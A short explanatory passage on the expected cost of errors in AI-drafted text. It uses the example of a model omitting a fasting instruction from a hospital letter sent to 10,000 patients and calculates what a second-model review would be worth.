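Small losses can add up when many people use the same answer. Suppose a model drafts a standard appointment letter and leaves out the instruction not to eat beforehand. One wasted appointment might cost £20, too little to justify a check. But if the hospital sends the letter to 10,000 patients and all their appointments are wasted, it loses £200,000. With the same 10% chance of an omission and 35% chance of catching it, showing the letter to another model would be worth £7,000.
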